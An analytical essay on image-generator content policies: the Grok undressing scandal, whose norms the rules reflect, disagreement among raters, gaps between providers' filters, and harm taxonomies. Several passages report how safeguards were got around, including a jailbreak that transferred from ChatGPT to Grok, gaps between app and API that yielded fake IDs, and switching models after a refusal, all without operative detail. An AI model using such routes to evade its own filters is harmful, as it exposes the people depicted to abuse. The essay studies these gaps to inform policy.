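Both states rely on consumer protection law, so their cases depend heavily on what the companies told the public. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and deliberately concealed risks. It also alleges that people could still make abusive pictures after X limited some features to paying users. Oregon makes similar claims about misleading assurances, and also alleges that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade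 practice. Popular AI gives the maximum penalty for each wilful violation as $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total would depend on how the courts count violations.

X's safety team replied that X and Grok prohibit sexual content involving minors and explicit pictures of real people made without their consent. It blamed users who deliberately got around the safeguards and said the company had since strengthened them. xAI has also begun suing some of those users, according to MPR News.

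The lawsuits could affect how other providers write their rules. A usage policy has usually helped to protect a company, which can cite it and blame the user who broke it. If Virginia wins, a company's assurances about its filters could become evidence against it when the filters fall short. Some providers might respond by improving their filters, and others by promising less. Promising less wouldn't help against Oregon's additional claim, though, which concerns what the companies offered people, regardless of what they said about it.

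## Whose norms the definitions carry

Laws, customers and scandals help explain why a provider restricts nudity or blood, but the provider still has to decide how much to allow. Three providers have used American film ratings as a guide.

Midjourney used to require that all content be PG-13, the rating for films that may be unsuitable for children under 13. In January 2026 Elon Musk cited the R rating, for films with some adult material, to defend what Grok could still make after the undressing scandal. BBC News' *X to stop Grok AI from undressing images of real people* (2026) quotes him as saying that Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)" for users who had turned on adult settings. He called this "the de facto standard in America" and said it would vary elsewhere with each country's laws.

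In March, according to Netflix Junkie's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards*, Musk gave a simpler rule for xAI's image generator: "If it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine." That seems to allow more than he did in January, since some R-rated films show people fully naked. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Sam Altman also compared ChatGPT's planned erotica to R-rated films.

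### What film ratings measure

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, set up the ratings with cinema owners as a guide for parents. According to its *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), the ratings aim to reflect "the current values of the majority of American parents". Everyone on the rating board is a parent with no other ties to the entertainment industry, and new raters must have a child aged between 5 and 15. Raters watch the whole film, vote, discuss it and vote again. The majority decides, according to the ratings website's *Frequently asked questions*, and the association surveys parents nationally to keep up with their concerns. An appeals board hears challenges to ratings.

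Midjourney's rules were stricter than the PG-13 rating it named. A PG-13 film may contain more than brief nudity, provided it generally isn't sexual, and violence that isn't both realistic and extreme. *Titanic*, in which a young man draws a naked woman, is PG-13, but Midjourney would have refused to make the drawing. Midjourney has since dropped PG-13 and now requires content to be "Safe For Work", which replaces the views of American parents with those of a hypothetical employer, presumably one who runs an office.

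The R rating is an even worse fit for Grok. The rating board tells parents what is in a film rather than deciding what filmmakers may show, and an R means that children under 17 need an adult with them. The board also judges each film as a whole. The R-rated *Schindler's List* shows naked prisoners in a concentration camp, but a user could ask Grok for a similar picture as a joke, with no story around it.

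Film ratings measure whether a film suits its audience, not whether it wrongs the people in it. Film raters seldom need to ask about consent because actors sign contracts, but the women whom Grok digitally undressed had made no such agreement. Musk excluded real people from his standard, but he couldn't have taken that exclusion from the R rating.

The ratings are also designed around American norms. *Fifty Shades of Grey* received an R in the United States, while France admitted 12-year-olds and Malaysia banned the film. Musk's allowance for other countries covers only their laws, so if most people in a country dislike topless pictures but no law there bans them, the American standard applies.

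The Motion Picture Association objects to technology companies using its labels. In October 2025, Meta announced that Instagram accounts for teenagers would follow a standard "guided by" PG-13. The association demanded that Meta stop, calling Meta's claims "false and highly misleading", Fortune (2025) reports. It argued that AI couldn't reproduce a method that depends on human judgment, according to TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using ‘PG-13’*. Meta replied that it had never claimed the ratings board would assess Instagram posts. The association has a commercial interest in protecting its brand, but its complaint also applies to image generators, because a provider that borrows the label benefits from public trust in the ratings without using the parents, votes and appeals that earned that trust.

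Even a plain list of body parts can reflect a norm. Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity*, a policy for its social networks, restricts "visible female nipples", and the American and European laws on intimate images also treat women's chests differently from men's. Musk's phrase "upper body nudity" presumably refers to women, since few people would think a shirtless man needed an adult setting. Most American and European viewers may find this distinction obvious, but it would classify as adult content an everyday portrait of a woman from a community where women go bare-chested.

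### Whether permissive rules are neutral

If any limit reflects somebody's norms, a company might try to impose as few as possible. Joanne Jang's view that AI lab employees should not be the arbiters of what people create suggests this approach. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, her March 2025 essay on ChatGPT's image rules, she wrote that OpenAI's staff asked themselves whether their discomfort with a request came from personal opinion or a risk of real-world harm.

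Jang's examples are persuasive. The model had previously refused requests to make a person's eyes "look more Asian" or to make someone heavier, which implied that looking Asian or being heavy was somehow offensive. She also argued that companies overlook what is lost when a model refuses. A harmful picture can cause a scandal, but nobody hears about the useful or funny pictures that people never got to make.

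But the new rule needs value judgments too. Suppose teenagers upload a photograph of a classmate and ask ChatGPT to make her heavier so that they can mock her. An illustrator might ask for the same change to a character in a children's book. If the software can't tell the two requests apart, OpenAI has to decide whether it is worse to insult heavy people by refusing or to help the bullies. Allowing the edit may be the better choice, but it still depends on OpenAI's values. Jang acknowledged that OpenAI made a similar choice about minors, deliberately putting stronger protection ahead of greater freedom.

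The distinction between harm and offence also belongs to a particular moral tradition. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. A Muslim who believes that a picture of Muhammad is wrong in itself doesn't accept that limit, so a rule that counts only harm excludes his objection from the start. Kate Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018), a study of how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter developed their rules, found that American lawyers steeped in American free-speech norms had overseen much of the work. OpenAI's approach resembles that of these platforms, although the resemblance doesn't prove that it came from them.

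In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A rule is neutral in aim if its makers don't intend to favour one way of life over another. It is neutral in effect if it doesn't favour one in practice, which Rawls thought impracticable. Jang's rules are fairly neutral in aim, and they let people with very different values make very different pictures. They can't be neutral in effect, because some people gain more from that freedom and others bear more of its burdens.

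The Grok scandal is an extreme example of unequal harm. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account on X posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put the sexualised share at about 65%, but it also counted images of men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000.

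These estimates also depend on definitions. The Center counted a person in swimwear as sexualised, so its total would include an innocent picture of a swimmer. The French nonprofit AI Forensics instead counted "minimal attire" and found it in more than half of a sample of over 20,000 Grok images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Most of the people in minimal attire were women, so it is clear that the harm falls mostly on women, even though the total is uncertain.

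OpenAI's rules required consent and would have prohibited most of these edits, so the scandal doesn't refute Jang's approach. But it exposes a weakness in her method of learning from how people use a product. The women in the pictures often weren't the users, and a company that studies only its users' requests will learn much more about how an image editor benefits users than about how it harms other people.

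### Who finds which images unsafe

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Google researchers (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) tested how much people's judgments of AI images depend on who they are. To build a dataset called DIVE, they recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, each with a different combination of gender, generation and ethnicity. Each person saw about 50 prompts with the resulting images, and rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

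The 1,000 images came from a public challenge in which people tried to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Of these, 450 were examples of possible bias, 300 of sexual content and 250 of violence. The researchers favoured images on which trained raters had disagreed, so people would probably agree more about ordinary pictures.

This table gives the probability that a person from the first group would give a higher score than a person from the second. A probability of 0.5 means no difference.

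| Groups compared | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z (18–27) and Gen X (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All these differences are statistically significant but small, and the one between generations is tiny. Individuals disagreed far more than groups did, with overall agreement at only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A company can therefore infer little about a rater's opinion of a particular picture from knowing that she is a Black woman.

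Raters in narrower groups sometimes agreed with one another more. Young Black raters agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else. For Gen Z as a whole, the ratio was only 1.04, so a company that sorted its raters by age alone would miss the stronger agreement among young Black raters.

Companies often collect three to five ratings of an image and average them, which hides both how strongly people object and who they are. Suppose ten people score two pictures from 0 to 4. Eight give the first picture 0 and two give it 4, while eight give the second picture 1 and two give it 0. Both average 0.8, but the first might be a racist caricature that appals the only two people who recognise it, and the second might be a slightly creepy clown. Small panels make this worse. If one person in ten belongs to the group that a caricature mocks, a company that picks five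 raters at random has a 59% chance of picking no one from that group.

Rastogi and colleagues simulated such panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged between 24 and 28 of the 450 bias images that a panel of other people would probably have passed. That is only about 6% of a set chosen for disagreement, but for these images the choice of raters determines the definition.

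The trained raters, who followed safety guidelines, classed only 24% of all the images as unsafe. They and two automated classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 bias images, and each passed many that the DIVE raters found harmful. The trained raters were applying a policy while the DIVE raters were giving their own views, so this doesn't show that the trained raters did their job badly. The study has no information about the trained raters' backgrounds, so it can't separate the effect of those backgrounds from the effect of training.

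Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. The DIVE raters gave higher scores when judging harm to others than harm to themselves. A company that asks raters whether a picture might upset someone else will therefore get a stricter filter than one that asks whether it upsets them, and the stricter filter may block pictures that the people it is meant to protect don't mind.

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) read the raters' 5,372 comments. Many of the reasons didn't fit the form's categories. People objected to distorted faces, for example, or worried about a child who seemed about to fall. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 raters marked the picture as violent, although one pointed out that it was supposed to be paint. For a picture of a secretary sitting on a table, 19 chose "sexual" and 18 chose "stereotype". A company whose form offered only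 "sexual" would have missed the complaint about sexism.

Raters may not even agree on what a picture shows. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) points out that a prompt can state that a man is Asian, but viewers may think he is of another ethnicity. Some would then see a stereotype where others saw none.

DIVE grouped people by ethnicity, not country, so it can't show how raters in different countries would differ. *Back to the Communities* (2025) asked people about AI images of their own countries. The Swiss evaluators thought every picture was stereotyped but none was demeaning. They thought stereotyped pictures of Switzerland could help its tourism, while Ugandan evaluators worried that stereotyped pictures of Uganda could harm theirs. One likely reason is that clichés about mountains and cheese attract visitors, while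 clichés about poverty put them off. The groups were too small to represent either country, but the result suggests that a rule against stereotypes would mean different things in each.

*CuRSE-Bench* tests pictures with a hidden meaning in one region, such as a scene that looks ordinary to outsiders but contains a local insult. Native speakers confirmed the meanings. Its general AI judge scored the harm of these prompts 0.82 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than its specialist judge for the relevant region did. The two judges gave similar scores to openly harmful prompts.

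A single standard can also be too strict. When the researchers applied their judges to an older test, the regional judges and the general judge all scored illegal activity at about 8. For health advice, the general judge gave 6.8, but the North American and South Asian judges both gave 3.2.

All these judges are software simulating people, so their scores are weak evidence about real people. When Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small Google model to answer as a member of a group, its ratings correlated with that group's at only about 0.23. *CuRSE-Bench* also leaves out symbols whose meaning people within a region dispute, which makes the test cleaner but makes each region look more united than it is.

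### Whose standards should govern

The rater studies show that people disagree, but they don't establish whose view a provider should follow. One answer is to apply the same standard of harm everywhere. A woman in Jakarta and a woman in Ohio are both humiliated when a stranger undresses them in a picture, and their protection should not depend on their national laws. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) used the scandal to argue for international regulation. David Kaye, a former United Nations expert on free expression, argued in *Speech Police* (2019) that platforms should base their rules on human rights law, which most governments have promised to respect.

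People agree on a universal standard mainly as long as it stays vague. The main treaty on civil rights lets governments restrict expression to protect public morals, so a company that consults it about nudity still has to rely on local opinion. Philosophers also disagree about harm. Jeremy Waldron, in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), argued that hateful displays harm people by undermining their assurance that others accept them as equals. Someone with a narrower idea of harm might see the same displays as merely offensive. Whoever writes a universal rule has to choose between these views, and so far American companies have usually written it.

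Local standards avoid this problem by letting each community decide. The US Supreme Court applied them to obscenity in *Miller v. California* (1973), holding that people in Maine and Mississippi need not accept material tolerated in Las Vegas. Local standards suit images whose meaning depends on where people see them, such as a swastika on a Diwali card. They also let small countries follow their own standards instead of ones set in San Francisco.

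The government or the majority often speaks for the community. PetaPixel reports that David Holz defended Midjourney's block on pictures of Xi Jinping by arguing that banning Chinese political satire served the "greater good". Techdirt objected that the block protected one of the world's most powerful officials and suited Midjourney's business. Nobody consulted the Chinese people who wanted to mock Xi, although they were part of the community too.

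Local standards also work badly when pictures cross borders. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court warned that applying community standards to the internet would mean judging everything by the standards of the most easily offended community. X's regional blocks on Grok create the opposite problem, because they let the most permissive country set the standard. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, made the related complaint in *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal* that protection was still arriving only after the abuse.

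A third answer is to let users choose. X defended its 2024 decision to allow adult content by citing "the autonomy of adults" to create what reflects their own beliefs and desires, The Daily Beast reports. Since people within every group disagree so much, individual settings would suit them better than any rule for women, Muslims or Americans as a whole. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Offense to Others* (1985) that offensive conduct could sometimes justify a ban, but that the case was much weaker if people could easily avoid it. His argument weakens the case for stopping an art student from generating a nude on her own computer, since nobody else has to look at it.

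User choice fails when the picture shows someone else. One woman whom Grok had sexualised wrote to it, "I didn't give you my permission", according to Conger and colleagues. Setting her own account to the strictest level would have made no difference, because the choice belonged to the man who typed the request. This objection is decisive for pictures of identifiable people but hardly applies to the Venus, so it would be reasonable to apply a universal rule to the first and leave the second to the user.

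Neither approach settles disputes such as those over satire of a prophet or a flag that some people revere and others fear. For these, a provider might look for a fair way to decide instead of the correct answer. Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed something similar for hospitals and insurers that ration health care. They argued that people who disagree about the right decision can still accept one as legitimate if the institution publishes its reasons, relies on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, hears appeals and makes sure it follows these steps. The film board meets some of these conditions, although it keeps most of its raters' names secret, while Midjourney once told users in its rules that it was not a democracy.

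Even a fair procedure requires someone to make substantive choices, such as who sits on the panel and whether a simple majority is enough. A panel with one Hindu and nine people who associate the swastika only with the Nazis could follow every step correctly and still ban the shopkeeper's card. Giving each group a veto would protect her, but it would also let any group ban pictures that mock it. Procedures are also slow, so at OpenAI's volume a panel could review the rules and a sample of the refusals, but software would still have to decide almost every request.

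## What gaps between definitions allow

A provider's rules bind only the people who use its service. If Midjourney refuses to make the nurse's diagram of breast self-examination, she can take her request to Stability AI. The man who wants to replace a stranger's winter coat with a bikini in an image can also try other providers.

If people can choose any image service, content is effectively prohibited only when every service bans it. All the large providers ban sexual images of children in their written policies, but not every service bans gore or pornography of invented adults. Midjourney's ban on blood keeps bloody images off its own service, which may be all the company wants, but it does little to stop people from getting them elsewhere.

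### Where the gaps lie

Providers differ in their filters as well as in their written rules. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. Google's model failed to return an image most often for prompts about race (44%), including neutral ones such as a prompt about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. In this case, the difference mainly helps honest users, who can get images from OpenAI that Google wrongly withholds.

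Other differences are more troubling. In tests by the Guardian, ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab from a picture of a woman when asked, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). Gemini first declined, on the ground that it couldn't alter real people's head coverings without their consent, but complied with a later request. The woman was AI-generated, so the edit wronged nobody, but the Guardian ran the tests after a French politician posted a picture of a real Muslim woman altered in much the same way. Nobody has established what software made that picture. Grok's usage policy bans "undressing" real people but doesn't settle whether removing a hijab counts, and many women who wear one would say it does.

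A gap can also open between a provider's written rule and its filter, so that users get images the rule forbids. Rewriting the rule wouldn't close this gap. According to Kern (2026), in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, researchers got past OpenAI's and Google's safeguards against nude images in October 2026, and newer models were reportedly even more vulnerable.

Whether a request is allowed can also depend on how the user makes it. OpenAI's 2025 rules let the magazine ask for a picture of the prime minister by name, but not upload her portrait without her consent. *VisualErase* (2026) describes a commercial service that refused researchers' requests to edit celebrity photographs in September, once after making the picture and once before. But some safeguards are weaker for pictures than for words. For example, OpenAI's general moderation model for developers checks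 for sexual content involving minors only in text.

The remaining gaps are between regions and between versions of one product. AI or Not, a company that sells detection software, tested 16 image models and obtained fake identity documents in 69 of 75 attempts. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* points to a gap between safeguards in consumer apps and in developer interfaces. AI or Not reports that two models declined some requests in their apps but fulfilled them through the developer interface. The company has a commercial interest in alarming results, but a provider could easily check this finding.

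Ahmed found that a slower version of ChatGPT refused to remove a label marking a government memo as fictional, while the fast version removed it. OpenAI had closed that gap by October.

Laws create regional gaps, as with X's blocks on Grok's edits, but language can create them too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested how well moderation systems distinguish hateful text from harmless text. Only four of the 55 combinations of system and language met the paper's standard. One classifier wrongly flagged between 39% and 62% of the harmless examples, depending on the language, and missed between 19% and 54% of the hateful ones. In languages where it missed less hateful text, it tended to flag more harmless text. The study didn't test image services, and three of its systems were built for a different task. But image services also check written prompts, so the same company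 could easily be too strict with requests in one language and too lax in another.

Because of these gaps, a user can get around one company's restrictions by finishing an image with another company's tool. Ahmed describes a tool that drew a scene of election fraud but left out the one incriminating detail, and another company's tool that added it. The first company handled the request fairly cautiously, but this did not stop the user from getting the complete image.

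### The arithmetic of choosing a service

If three services each stop 95% of a certain kind of request, and their failures are independent (a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another), then all three will stop about 86% of those requests (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The other 14% or so will get through at least one service. With ten such services, about 40% would get through at least one.

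The table compares this with some other invented cases:

| What the three services do | Requests that get through at least one |
|---|---|
| Each stops 95%, independently | 14% |
| Two stop 95% and one stops 50% | 55% |
| Two stop 99% and one stops 50% | 51% |
| Two stop 95% and one allows the content | 100% |
| Each stops 95%, and all miss the same requests | 5% |

The weakest service affects the total most. If two careful companies improve their filters from 95% to 99%, the total falls only from 55% to 51%. If the careless company improves its filter to 95% instead, the total falls to 14%. A strict provider can therefore spend a lot on its filter and do little to protect the woman in the winter coat, though it does avoid making the picture itself.

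A provider can suspend an account after several blocked requests, but it doesn't normally know when other companies have refused the same person.

This assumes that people try every service. Many won't, and a refusal may stop someone acting on a whim. Those who do try other services seem to gather where the restrictions are weakest. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexual AI videos online come disproportionately from a small number of open-weight models, which people obtain largely through a few websites. The popularity of those models may partly explain this, but the pattern is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

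### Why services may fail together

Failures of different providers' filters are unlikely to be fully independent, because some requests are hard for any filter to judge and companies train their models on much of the same internet data with similar methods.

Most of the evidence comes from outside image generation. In a classic experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers worked separately from one specification, but their programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent repetition in which AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of the program, again with substantial overlap in their failures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors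 rose and fell exactly together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers in a system may therefore overstate how varied it is.

OpenAI's and xAI's written rules differ considerably, but a jailbreak that the security company Mindgard had found in ChatGPT also got Grok to create sexual and violent images, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). It didn't work reliably, since Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it.

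Shared failures bring the 14% in the example closer to 5%, because a request that gets past one service would often get past the others too. On average, this is good for the people whom filters protect, but it also means that some requests succeed at whichever service the user tries first.

### Harmful images that look harmless

Many definitions in providers' policies concern what a picture shows. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers pictures that are dangerous because of what people can do with them. A forged bank record contains no blood or nudity, but it can help someone commit fraud. One of the paper's examples is a cheerful cartoon poster that gives unsafe medication advice.

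Zhu and colleagues distinguish five harmful uses of a picture:

- helping someone carry out a dangerous act
- fabricating evidence
- imitating a website or an app
- borrowing the authority of an institution or profession
- making a harmful message more persuasive

One study tested 11 image generators from OpenAI, Google, xAI, ByteDance and Alibaba with 669 requests covering ten areas of risk. AI agents drafted the requests. At least four of five human reviewers had to approve each one, and their criteria included whether it had a clear harmful objective.

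On average, the generators refused 2.45% of the requests. The strictest, GPT Image 2, refused 36 of the 669 (5.38%), and the most permissive refused three. When the generators didn't refuse, they mostly drew what was requested rather than something safer. Three AI judges scored how fully each picture carried out the harmful aim, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.46. Human raters who checked 300 of the pictures largely agreed with the judges. Although GPT Image 2 refused most often, the pictures it did make scored highest for harm, probably because it is good at drawing what people ask for.

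Refusals are so rare that a dishonest user has little need to try other providers. A lack of rules doesn't fully explain this. OpenAI prohibits fraud and impersonation whatever the picture looks like, but a film company might want the same forged bank record as a prop, and the finished picture wouldn't show which use was intended.

Nano Banana 2 refused only 2.99% of these harmful requests. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, it returned no image about seven times as often. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted failures differently, but it suggests that the model's filter reacts more to sensitive subjects, such as race and religion, than to harmful uses.

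Checking finished pictures with existing safety detectors didn't help much. Zhu and colleagues tested five detectors on 500 harmful pictures, and each recognised between 1.6% and 44% of them. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, caught 62.6% when it applied a general safety policy. It caught 90.8% when the researchers instead had it check, for each of the five uses, whether the picture contained the relevant content, whether it posed a substantive harm, whether its presentation supported that harm, and whether any context made it harmless. So the problem is at least partly that software has been applying the wrong criteria.

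GPT-5.4 flagged none of 200 harmless pictures of the same kinds with either method. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A filter that flags 1% of harmless pictures would still have about a 13% chance of flagging none of 200.

### Storefronts and OpenAI's approval rule

Several companies now offer many providers' models in one place, so users no longer have to open another account, and perhaps pay for another subscription, to change providers. Scenario offers image models from Google, ByteDance, OpenAI, Black Forest Labs and others, all available on every plan, including the free one. Its *Content Policy & Copyright* tells users that a request blocked on one model will often succeed on another, because every provider runs its own filter. Scenario also usually refunds the cost of a blocked request, so a user can try a rival provider's model within seconds and at almost no cost.

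Being able to switch models helps honest customers. Google's filter may stop a game studio from generating characters it owns, because the filter can't distinguish an owner from an infringer. Scenario can't lift the block or even find out what triggered it, so switching models is a sensible remedy. But it works even if no one knows whether the original refusal was a mistake.

Scenario itself rejects prompts that refer to sexual content involving minors, whichever model the user has chosen. It also checks uploaded pictures for sexual content, but only on the free plan. Scenario doesn't give a reason for the difference, but paying customers may be easier to identify and hold responsible.

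Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required intermediaries, meaning companies that let others "directly access OpenAI models", to get its approval in advance. An app doesn't need approval merely because it uses an OpenAI model for one of its own features. A greeting-card app with a button for making pictures is clearly exempt, but it is less clear whether a design tool that lets its users pick GPT Image from a menu needs approval.

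Companies approved to provide access to OpenAI's models must match its safeguards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement, according to *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. This could narrow the gap between ChatGPT and other services that run on OpenAI's models. If one of these companies closes the account of someone who keeps asking for nude pictures of a colleague, that person may also lose access to the other models it sells.

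The rule can do little about the gap between providers, because it gives OpenAI no control over a rival's model offered through the same service. Preventing image misuse may not be its main purpose. OpenAI introduced it together with tighter restrictions on using its models to train competing ones, and an intermediary can make that kind of copying harder to trace.

A storefront could go further and block a request on every model once one provider refuses it. That would stop the man with the bikini request from switching to another model, but it would also impose the strictest provider's filter on everyone. The game studio, for example, could no longer switch models after a refusal. A milder policy would be to review refused requests more closely instead of blocking them, and only when they involve real people.

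### Whether uniform rules would spread a shared weakness

Providers could close the gaps between their definitions by all adopting the same rules, but the usual objection is that a weakness in those rules could then be exploited at every provider. Researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same system. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because everyone makes the same mistakes.

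The reply is weaker here than it seems. Variety protects a company that runs several checks in a row, since a prohibited picture has to get past all of them, but it helps someone choosing between services, who has to get past only one. In the table above, three services with identical failures let through 5% of requests, while three with independent failures let through 14%. Mindgard's technique also worked on both ChatGPT and Grok despite their different rules, so providers may have less useful variety to lose than they think.

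But many users don't try other services, so they never encounter a weakness that only another service has. If every service had the same weakness, a trick that spread on social media could work for hundreds of millions of people on the tools they already use.

Uniform definitions would also spread mistakes that block honest users. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes work on how systems with shared components repeatedly exclude the same people. If every provider adopted Midjourney's rule on nudity, all of them would refuse the nurse's request.

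Providers could share a written rule and still build different filters, since equally accurate models often disagree about individual cases. Different filters would avoid some shared mistakes, but users could again look for one that fails. Which risk is worse depends on the image. Strict rules against undressing an identifiable stranger would block few legitimate requests, even if every provider adopted them. Far more people have a good reason to want a diagram of a breast, and if one service refuses, another with different rules is often their only practical alternative.

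## Whether one standard taxonomy is feasible

Providers could share a taxonomy and still allow different images. A standard could specify the names of categories, their definitions, or which images are prohibited.

Midjourney, Adobe and Stability AI all use the word "gore". If they also agreed on a definition, say visible blood, open wounds and severed body parts, Midjourney could keep refusing the museum's painting of the Somme and Adobe could keep allowing it, because they would still differ on how much gore to allow.

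A shared category name does little for users and can mislead them, as the word "pornographic" does. If providers also shared definitions, the museum's designer could compare services without having to interpret each policy separately. She would get the same answer everywhere only if providers also agreed on what to prohibit, and she would welcome that agreement only if it allowed her request.

### Lists that researchers have built

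Researchers have already built several common taxonomies, mostly to test models or train filters. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) draws on the policies of seven companies and models: DALL·E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Microsoft, Meta and Google. It merges them into six categories (pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity) with 14 subcategories.

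*SafeVision* has nine unsafe categories and cites the company rules behind each one. *AILuminate*, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazards, including hate, defamation, privacy, sexual content and child sexual exploitation.

The AIR 2024 taxonomy is far more detailed. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) identifies 314 types of risk in company policies and in rules from the EU, the US and China. According to *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), which turns the taxonomy into a test, the risk types were extracted by hand and grouped into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four.

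| List | Main sources | Categories | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven policies | 6, divided into 14 | Testing image generators |
| *SafeVision* | Rules of six named providers | 9 | Training an image filter |
| *AILuminate* | Work by companies, academics and civil society groups | 12 | Testing chatbots |
| *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* | 16 policies from nine companies, and eight government frameworks | 314, in four levels | Comparing policies and laws |

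AIR 2024 catalogs what companies and governments have tried to restrict. It loses the least detail, but it can include a risk even if most of the companies don't agree that it belongs there. A provider that adopted all 314 categories would take on other companies' concerns as well as its own.

*AILuminate* is closer to an agreed standard, but it is a poor fit for images. The tests MLCommons lists all evaluate written answers, although one also accepts pictures in the request. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, says *AILuminate*'s hazards focus on activities that are usually illegal in most jurisdictions. Gore is usually legal, so none of the 12 hazards clearly covers the museum's painting.

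### What merging loses

Zhang and colleagues' list has no category for sexual images of children, though providers agree about these more than about anything else. It also has none for hate, self-harm or lack of consent. The method may explain some of these gaps. The team tested its prompts by generating pictures from them, and generating sexual images of children is a crime in many countries. Consent isn't visible in a picture, so a list of risky visual elements has no obvious place for it. So the man who wants to put a stranger in a bikini breaks a rule on this list only if the picture is sexually provocative.

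Merging rules can also change what they prohibit. *SafeVision* has a category for disasters and emergencies, based partly on Adobe's ban on deceptive content that could cause real-world harm. But the category covers all images of earthquakes, floods and fires, so it would include an accurate picture of a volcano for a geography textbook. Another category includes any image containing alcohol or cigarettes. *SafeVision* cites Adobe's ban on illegal goods and Google's ban on instructions for obtaining or making them as sources for this category, but neither ban covers a picture of wedding guests drinking champagne.

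Both changes replace a test of purpose or deception with a test of what the picture shows. That suits a filter, whose only input is the picture, but the list no longer describes the companies' rules.

The nine categories also have very unequal support. *SafeVision* cites all six providers for hate and for sexual content, three for self-harm, and only Runway, which makes video and image generators, for animal cruelty. People who see only the list of categories can't tell that one of them rests on a single company's policy.

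Any list built from policies also goes out of date as the policies change. *SafeVision* relies on an OpenAI rule against all nudity and on Midjourney's PG-13 standard, neither of which is in the companies' current policies.

### One painting in two taxonomies

The art student's painting of Venus shows how two taxonomies can conflict. Zhang and colleagues define explicit pornography as nudity, sexual acts or genitalia shown "with the intent to arouse", so the painting might not qualify. But the reasons their annotators recorded for using the label include exposed genitals or female breasts "regardless of context or artistic intent", which would make the painting explicit pornography.

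*SafeVision* has a second list of 15 categories for a harder set of test images. In that list, the painting belongs under "Normal", which explicitly includes paintings, sculptures and "art pieces depicting an exposed person". The same painting is therefore classed as pornography in one taxonomy and as harmless in the other.

Renaming the categories wouldn't fix this, because somebody would have to look at every picture again. Pictures that Zhang and colleagues label as explicit pornography would have to go into at least three of *SafeVision*'s categories: "Adult" for a photograph of a couple having sex, "Woman Breast" for a topless photograph, and "Normal" for the Venus.

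Even within *SafeVision*, two category lists classify the nurse's diagram of breast self-examination differently. The nine-category list treats nudity as sexual unless it has an educational or artistic context, so the diagram counts as safe. The 15-category list puts any exposed female nipple under "Woman Breast" and makes no exception for medicine.

The longer list also has categories for identity cards, raised middle fingers and social media profiles. It names Japanese and Taiwanese documents and a badge from Openchat, a feature of the messaging app LINE, which suggests somebody wrote it for a chat service in those markets. It may work well there, but it would be of little use to an art college.

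Categories within one list can overlap too. About a sixth of Zhang and colleagues' prompts have two or more labels, and 558 are labeled both bloody and terrifying. If one company reported such pictures under violence and another under disturbing content, their figures would differ even if their models behaved identically.

### Filters that read a written policy

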